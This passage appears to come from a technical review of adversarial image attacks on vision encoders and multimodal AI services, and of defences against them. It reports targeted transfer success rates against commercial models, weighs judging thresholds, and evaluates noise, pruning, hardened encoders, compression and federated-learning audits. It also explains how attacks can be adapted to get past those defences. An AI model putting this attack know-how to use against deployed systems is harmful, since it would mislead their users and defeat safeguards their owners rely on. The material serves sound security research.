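| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.8% | 42.5% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.6% | 53.5% | 82.2% |

The AnyAttack column is a rough control. AnyAttack uses the same perturbation budget and judge but fails to transfer, producing a match in less than 1% of cases, so neither the size of the perturbation nor a lenient judge can explain the results in the last column.

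In August 2026, Jia and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The attack's average success rate was 66.7%, compared with 75.0% on the six earlier services. The August figure is the fairer estimate for an attacker who can't query the services, because Jia and colleagues had chosen some of the attack's settings by measuring success on the earlier ones. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because the strongest older method's success rate also fell, from 58.9% to about 45%.

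Jia and colleagues succeeded on 82.1% of pairs against Qwen2.5-VL-7B with no access to the victim's encoder and a budget of 16/255. Zini and colleagues had the encoder of the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B and more than three times the budget, but reached 25.0%. The two studies also used different judges and pictures, but the gap suggests that Zini and colleagues' targeted success rates were low because their attack was simpler, rather than because the victims were especially robust.

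### What counts as a success

Judging whether an attack has worked is harder when a model writes a free description than when it chooses from a fixed list of classes, because a description can be partly right. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results with a similarity score threshold of 0.9, whereas Jia and colleagues use 0.5. Both papers test Jia and colleagues' method, FOA-Attack, and its predecessor, M-Attack, on two of the same services.

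| Attack and service | Average similarity (Jia and colleagues) | Success at 0.5 | Average similarity (the other paper) | Success at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, GPT-5.4 | 0.255 | 21.9% | 0.268 | 0.3% |
| M-Attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.384 | 42.5% | 0.402 | 3.1% |
| FOA-Attack, GPT-5.4 | 0.296 | 29.6% | 0.300 | 0.6% |
| FOA-Attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.417 | 47.4% | 0.444 | 3.5% |

The average similarities are nearly the same in both papers, so the attacks were about equally effective, and almost all of the difference in success rates comes from the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, even the strongest attack in the second paper succeeded only 3.3% to 15.0% of the time. A score of 0.5 means roughly that the description has the right main subject, which may be enough to get past a content filter but isn't enough to put a specific detail in the answer. However, two accurate descriptions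 of the same picture may also score below 0.9, and neither paper reports how often they do.

### Limits of testing a live service

A company can replace or adjust the model behind a service without notice, so each result applies only to the days of the test. In published results, newer versions are not consistently easier or harder to attack. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports targeted success of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. In *SGHA-Attack* (2026), M-Attack succeeded on only 7% of images against the older Claude 3.5, far below its rates on newer Claude models in Jia and colleagues' table, although the two studies' conditions may differ. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which alters both an image and its caption and asks the model whether they match, found small GPT-5 models more robust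 than small GPT-4.1 models.

Outsiders also don't know how a service resizes, crops or compresses an image. If an attack fails, the encoder may be robust to it, or this preprocessing may have destroyed the perturbation. If it succeeds, researchers still can't tell whether the hidden encoder resembles their surrogates. They therefore need open models, rather than commercial services, to measure how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know the encoder.

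Because each query costs money, some tests use small samples, which can mislead. Jia and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 85.5% across the six services on the 100 pairs they used to choose their settings, but 75.0% on the full 1,000 pairs.

Researchers rarely publish failed attacks. Those that appear are mostly older methods in comparison tables, such as AnyAttack and Chain of Attack, which averaged 0.6% and 0.1% on the six services. Jia and colleagues ran these methods with their own surrogates, and the methods' inventors might have obtained better results with other settings. Outsiders don't know how many other attacks the research groups tried on the same services and abandoned.

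## Tests of defences

Whether keeping the head secret protects a model depends on how much an attacker loses by not having it.

### What secrecy withholds

Hiding the head only slightly weakens untargeted attacks on image classifiers. Pulfer and colleagues' attack on a DINOv2 classifier did almost as much damage without access to the head as with it. Hiding the head helped more in Silva and colleagues' test on depth estimation, where the attack without access added about half as much error as the attack with access. The margin condition implies that hiding the head should help most when it has only two classes, but the experiments on public encoders hardly cover that case.

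Some systems have no output head. An image search engine, for example, may return the stored pictures whose features are closest to those of the query. Zhou and colleagues tested AdvEncoder on this kind of search with six encoders. One fixed perturbation with a budget of 10/255 lowered the average precision of the first ten results from 75.4% to 22.9% on STL-10 and from 87.5% to 40.0% on traffic signs.

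An owner can also hide which encoder the model uses. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* tests this by training the perturbation generator on one encoder and attacking victim models built on others. The encoders were all ResNet-18 networks pretrained on CIFAR-10 with different self-supervised methods. When the generator was trained on the victim's own encoder, the victim put nearly every attacked CIFAR-10 image in the attacker's chosen class. When the encoders differed, the attack's success rate averaged 73% over the 32 pairs, compared with about 10% by chance, and ranged from 4% to almost 100%.

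Hiding the encoder therefore makes the attack less reliable but does not stop it, at least among encoders this similar. It gave more protection in Pulfer and colleagues' test with iBOT and DINOv2. But the number of popular public encoders is limited, and an attacker can optimise one perturbation against several at once, as Jia and colleagues did with five.

### Four defences against AdvEncoder

Zhou and colleagues tested their attack against four common defences. The owner of the victim model can apply the first three, but the publisher of the encoder would have to apply the fourth.

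| Defence | What the defender does | Reported effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Adds Gaussian noise to every input | Perturbation slightly weaker, patch almost unaffected |
| Fine-tuning | Retrains the whole encoder with the head | Attack still strong |
| Pruning | Removes 10% to 70% of the weights | Attack still effective |
| Adversarial training | Trains the encoder on adversarial examples | Perturbation slightly weaker, patch unaffected |

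The encoders were pretrained on ImageNet. In the default setting, the attacker had images from the same dataset as the victim's task, CIFAR-10. Without any defence, the victim built on the SimCLR encoder had a clean accuracy of 69.51%. The perturbation succeeded on 71.94% of images and the patch on 90.30%. The paper plots the results with defences as curves without giving the numbers, so it is hard to tell how many points each defence gained or lost.

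The model's accuracy fell considerably as the noise grew, but the attack weakened only slightly at a noise level of 0.03, which is 7.65/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise adds a second, undirected change to the image rather than cancelling the perturbation. By Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, a perfectly aimed change of 10/255 to these images' 12,288 values moves the score about 145 times as far as typical noise of 7.65/255. A real universal perturbation is much less well aimed, but it could lose much of that advantage before noise mattered.

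Pruning and fine-tuning change the encoder, but they protect its owner only if they change how it responds to the perturbation. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a single encoder, MoCo v2+, on ten classes from each dataset. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on all of ImageNet and got the opposite result, which suggests that Zhou and colleagues may have retrained the encoder too little to make a difference.

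Adversarial training should be the most promising of the four defences, since it prepares the encoder for small, deliberately harmful changes. The researchers adversarially trained the SimCLR encoder on ImageNet and found that this weakened the attack, but a larger perturbation budget made up for the loss. Such training doesn't usually prepare a model for the patch, because the patch has no limit on its pixel values.

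The paper describes an attacker who responds to a defence only by raising the budget, without adjusting the perturbation to the noise or the pruning. For the hardened encoder, the paper doesn't specify whether the attacker computed the perturbation on that encoder or on the original. If it was the original, an attacker who used the hardened encoder would probably have done better, and the defence's small effect would have been even smaller.

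### Encoders with stable features

The publisher of an encoder doesn't know what heads its users will train, which is also the attacker's difficulty. Both can work on the features instead. Suppose that no perturbation within the budget can move an image's features by more than s:

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ s.

If an attack can move an image's features by at most s, Nern and colleagues' margin theorem guarantees that a linear head's answer won't change when those features are further than s from every decision boundary. A similar limit holds for smooth nonlinear heads. The model's publisher can try to reduce s without labels or access to the heads, and a smaller s helps a head that classifies skin lesions as much as one that classifies traffic signs.

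A small s is worthless on its own, however. Dividing all features by ten makes s ten times smaller, but it also brings every image ten times closer to the boundaries, so nothing improves. An encoder that outputs the same features for every image has an s of zero and can't classify anything. One way to avoid both problems is to start from an ordinary encoder f₀ and train a copy f to minimise the average of

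max over δ of |f(x + δ) − f₀(x)|².

The maximum includes δ = 0, so the new encoder must also stay close to the old one on clean images. Heads that users trained on f₀ may therefore still work with the new encoder.

This training makes the encoder give up some real detail because an attacker could fake it. Suppose two images differ by at most 2ε at every pixel. The image halfway between them is within ε of both, so its features are within s of each image's features, and the two images' features are at most 2s apart. A linear head can't give the two images different answers with guaranteed protection for both, because their features would have to be on opposite sides of the boundary, each more than s from it, and therefore more than 2s apart. At a budget of 8/255, an encoder can't offer this protection for any distinction that rests on changes of 16/255 or less, such as a faint shadow on a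 scan.

In Mei and colleagues' 2025 results, LLaVA-1.5 had a caption score on clean images of 102.4 with FARE, the hardened version of CLIP, and 115.5 with ordinary CLIP. That is a loss of about 11%, assuming that both figures are for the same size of model. Perturbations made on ordinary CLIP lowered the score with FARE by only two points, but the attacker in that test wasn't using the victim's encoder. FARE is public, so an attacker who knew that the victim used it could compute the perturbation on FARE directly. Publishing a hardened encoder also gives attackers a better surrogate for other victims.

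Nern and colleagues' 2022 experiments tested the defence more severely, because their PGD attack had access to both the hardened encoder and the true head. Under perturbations of up to 8/255, their CIFAR-10 classifier kept about three fifths of its clean accuracy, but fine-tuning the encoder removed nearly all of this protection.

Their failed clothing classifier also shows that stable features protect every head only if s is small for the images the victim receives. A clinic that builds on an encoder hardened on photographs would therefore need to test it on scans.

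### Compressing faces below one kilobyte

A defence can also clean the input instead of changing the model. Lossy compression is an obvious candidate because it discards fine detail, which is what many no-box attacks consist of. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, Hurtik and Sochor (2026) studied how to store a face in a barcode on an identity document, which has room for only 1,024 or even 512 bytes. They compared existing image formats with two of their own compressors, neural networks trained to preserve the information a face recogniser uses. In August 2026 they reported how each performs on faces that an attacker altered before compression.

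They ran three no-box attacks:

- The high-frequency attack replaces a face's own fine detail with other fine detail, much like Hybrid Image Transformation.
- The auto-encoder attack follows Li and colleagues' prototypical reconstruction. Its small network learned to turn each photograph into the average picture of that person. It trained on 3,854 photographs of 400 people, far more than Li and colleagues allowed their attacker.
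- The CLIP attack computes the perturbation on CLIP's public image encoder.

The attacker never saw the four face recognisers used as victims. Hurtik and Sochor measured the cosine similarity between a recogniser's features for the original face and the altered one, which is 1 when there is no attack. With a perturbation budget of 15.3/255 and no compression, the average similarity fell to 0.63 for each of the first two attacks and to 0.76 for CLIP.

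The effect of compression was measured by subtracting the cosine for the compressed altered face from the cosine for the compressed clean face. The next table gives this difference as a share of the attack's effect without compression. A low share is good for the defender. The error rate is for clean studio portraits and one of the recognisers, ArcFace, at the setting where it wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person.

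| Format | Bytes | Error rate, no attack | High-frequency attack left | Auto-encoder attack left | CLIP attack left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG 2000 | 1,024 | 3.23% | 19% | 31% | 9% |
| JPEG | 1,024 | 0.25% | 71% | 75% | 41% |
| WebP | 1,024 | 0.09% | 83% | 88% | 63% |
| Larger trained compressor | 1,024 | 0.14% | 90% | 80% | 57% |
| JPEG 2000 | 512 | 19.5% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| JPEG | 512 | 33.4% | 15% | 12% | 4% |
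| Larger trained compressor | 512 | 0.22% | 95% | 83% | 60% |

The compression formats that remove the attack also make clean faces harder to recognise. JPEG 2000 at 1,024 bytes eliminates most of each attack, but its error rate on clean faces is about 36 times that of WebP. The larger trained compressor keeps faces almost perfectly recognisable at 512 bytes but leaves nearly all of the high-frequency attack in place. Hurtik and Sochor suspect that its final stage restores fine detail, including detail added by the attacker. Its training objective may also contribute, because a compressor that learns to preserve the identity a recogniser assigns to a face will also preserve a false identity added by an attacker.

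The low shares at 512 bytes probably overstate the protection. Suppose compression lowers the cosine for a clean face from 1 to 0.30 and the cosine for an altered face from 0.63 to 0.28. The difference of only 0.02 would suggest a nearly complete defence, even though the recogniser could no longer match either face. Hurtik and Sochor recognise this trade-off and advise reading the attack results together with those for clean faces.

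They also don't report a success rate, meaning how often an altered photograph failed to match its owner. A drop in cosine similarity matters only if it takes the score below the recogniser's threshold. The tests have no random-noise control. The ranking of the formats looks solid, though, because it was similar for all three attacks and for a second collection of everyday photographs.

None of the attacks took the compression into account. Hurtik and Sochor leave testing an attack that does to future work. They point out that the format of an identity document is normally a public standard, so a real attacker would know it.

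### Auditing the other party

In vertical federated learning, the attacker may be a business partner who sends false features. The task party could look for unusual features, and Huang and colleagues tested three earlier detectors that do this. With half of all inferences tampered with, the detectors caught only 29% of the tampered inferences on average, and about half of their alarms were wrong. These detectors were designed for attacks during training. The attack, VeFIT, also keeps its false features close to the honest ones to evade any detector of unusual features.

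Huang and colleagues' own scheme, VeFIA, checks whether the data party computed the features honestly, regardless of what they look like. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the data party's processor that the data party can't read or alter.

1. Before the parties match their customer records, the protected hardware computes a hash of the data party's dataset, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
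2. After training, the task party checks the model's accuracy on secretly chosen validation samples, and the hardware stores a hash of the model.
3. During use, the task party secretly picks a random sample of its requests. The hardware checks both hashes and computes the first layers of the data party's encoder again. The coordinator computes the remaining layers.
4. The task party compares these results with the features the data party sent.

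If the data party tampers with a share K of N inferences and the task party checks a share W, the chance of catching at least one false result is

1 − C(N − KN, WN) / C(N, WN),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For CIFAR-10, N was 15,000 and W was 0.35%, or about 52 checks. If 1% of the results are false, the chance that 52 checks all miss them is about 0.99⁵², or 59%, so one round of auditing catches the cheat 41% of the time. After ten such rounds, the chance rises to more than 99%.

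The paper's main claim is a 99.99% chance of detection once tampering exceeds 5.4% of inferences, a threshold averaged over four very different cases.

| Task | Share checked | Tampering needed for 99.99% detection, by the formula | The same, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 34.4% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| Credit card fraud | 39.6% | 0.011% | 0.010% |
| Medical-MNIST | 0.42% | 11.69% | 10.40% |
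| CIFAR-10 | 0.35% | 16.15% | 11.21% |

The share checked is much lower for images because the protected hardware runs convolutional layers slowly, and Huang and colleagues chose W so that the checks finish at the same time as the ordinary computation. The 5.4% comes from the measured column, but the formula's average of 7.0% is the safer guide. At 11.21% tampering, 52 random checks have about a 99.8% chance of finding a false result. Telling 99.8% from 99.99% would take thousands of repeated trials.

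With VeFIA, the joint model's accuracy fell by 0.51% on average, because the data party adds noise to its intermediate results to stop the coordinator from reconstructing customers' data. The reported time overhead was 0.56%. VeFIA identified every false inference among those it checked and raised no false alarms.

The defence limits large-scale cheating much better than it prevents a single false answer. VeFIT lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by 32 points when it affects every image, so tampering with 16% of images would lower it by about five points, and detection is almost certain at that rate. But a partner who wants just one wrong decision runs only a 0.35% risk of detection on the image task and a 39.6% risk on the card-fraud task.

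Huang and colleagues tested VeFIA against VeFIT without adapting the attack to evade the audit. A cleverer perturbation wouldn't evade it, since any features that differ from the honest result count as false. The data party would have to cheat less often or get around the checks. It could falsify records before the first hash, because a hash shows only that data haven't changed since then. The researchers answer that such falsification would hurt accuracy in training and make the task party refuse to cooperate. This is convincing for widespread changes but less so for a handful of records. They also assume that the coordinator doesn't collude with the data party and that nobody breaks the protected hardware. An audit also wouldn't catch an outsider's adversarial image, because the data party would process it honestly.

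### Attackers who know the defence

An attack that ignores a defence can fail even when a simple change would make it work. For example, suppose changes to two neighbouring pixels affect a class score with weights 3 and −1, and each pixel can change by at most ε. The best attack raises the first pixel and lowers the second, which raises the score by 4ε. If the model's owner blurs each image by replacing both pixels with their average, the two changes cancel and the score stays the same. An attacker who knows about the blur would instead raise both pixels by ε, which raises their average by ε and the score by 3ε − ε = 2ε. The blur halves the attack's strength, but a test with the old attack would suggest that it stops the attack completely.

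The same could happen with compression. A compressor rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its output the same and the gradient is zero. An attacker can get around this by running the real compressor on the image but computing the gradient as if rounding left its input unchanged. Hurtik and Sochor give this kind of approximation as the way to attack through their compressor. It would favour coarser perturbations that survive compression, but these may be less harmful or easier to see, so the defence might keep some of its value.

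None of this requires the victim's outputs. The attacker needs to know the defence and can put a copy of it in front of a surrogate. VeFIT's attacker, for example, prepares for detectors without any feedback from the working system. If the defence is secret, the attacker can still list plausible ones and optimise the average loss over all of them:

max over δ of E_T[L(f(T(x + δ)))],

where T is a randomly chosen defence and L is the attacker's loss on a surrogate f. Input diversity, with its random resizing, already works this way.

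An attacker who can't see the model's outputs can't check which guess about the defence was right. Someone with query access could try ten perturbations, each made for a different compressor, and keep the one that works. A no-box attacker has to choose one perturbation in advance, and one made to survive all ten compressors will usually be weaker against each than one made for that compressor alone. A secret choice among many different defences should therefore help more against no-box attackers than against those who can query the model, although none of the tests above measures how much more.

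Owners have the head, the encoder and the defence, so they can run PGD through the whole system instead of guessing how well an attacker will adapt. An attacker who lacks the head will rarely beat a strong attack of this kind. Nern and colleagues tested their hardened encoders this way, but the published results for noise, pruning and face compression come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence.
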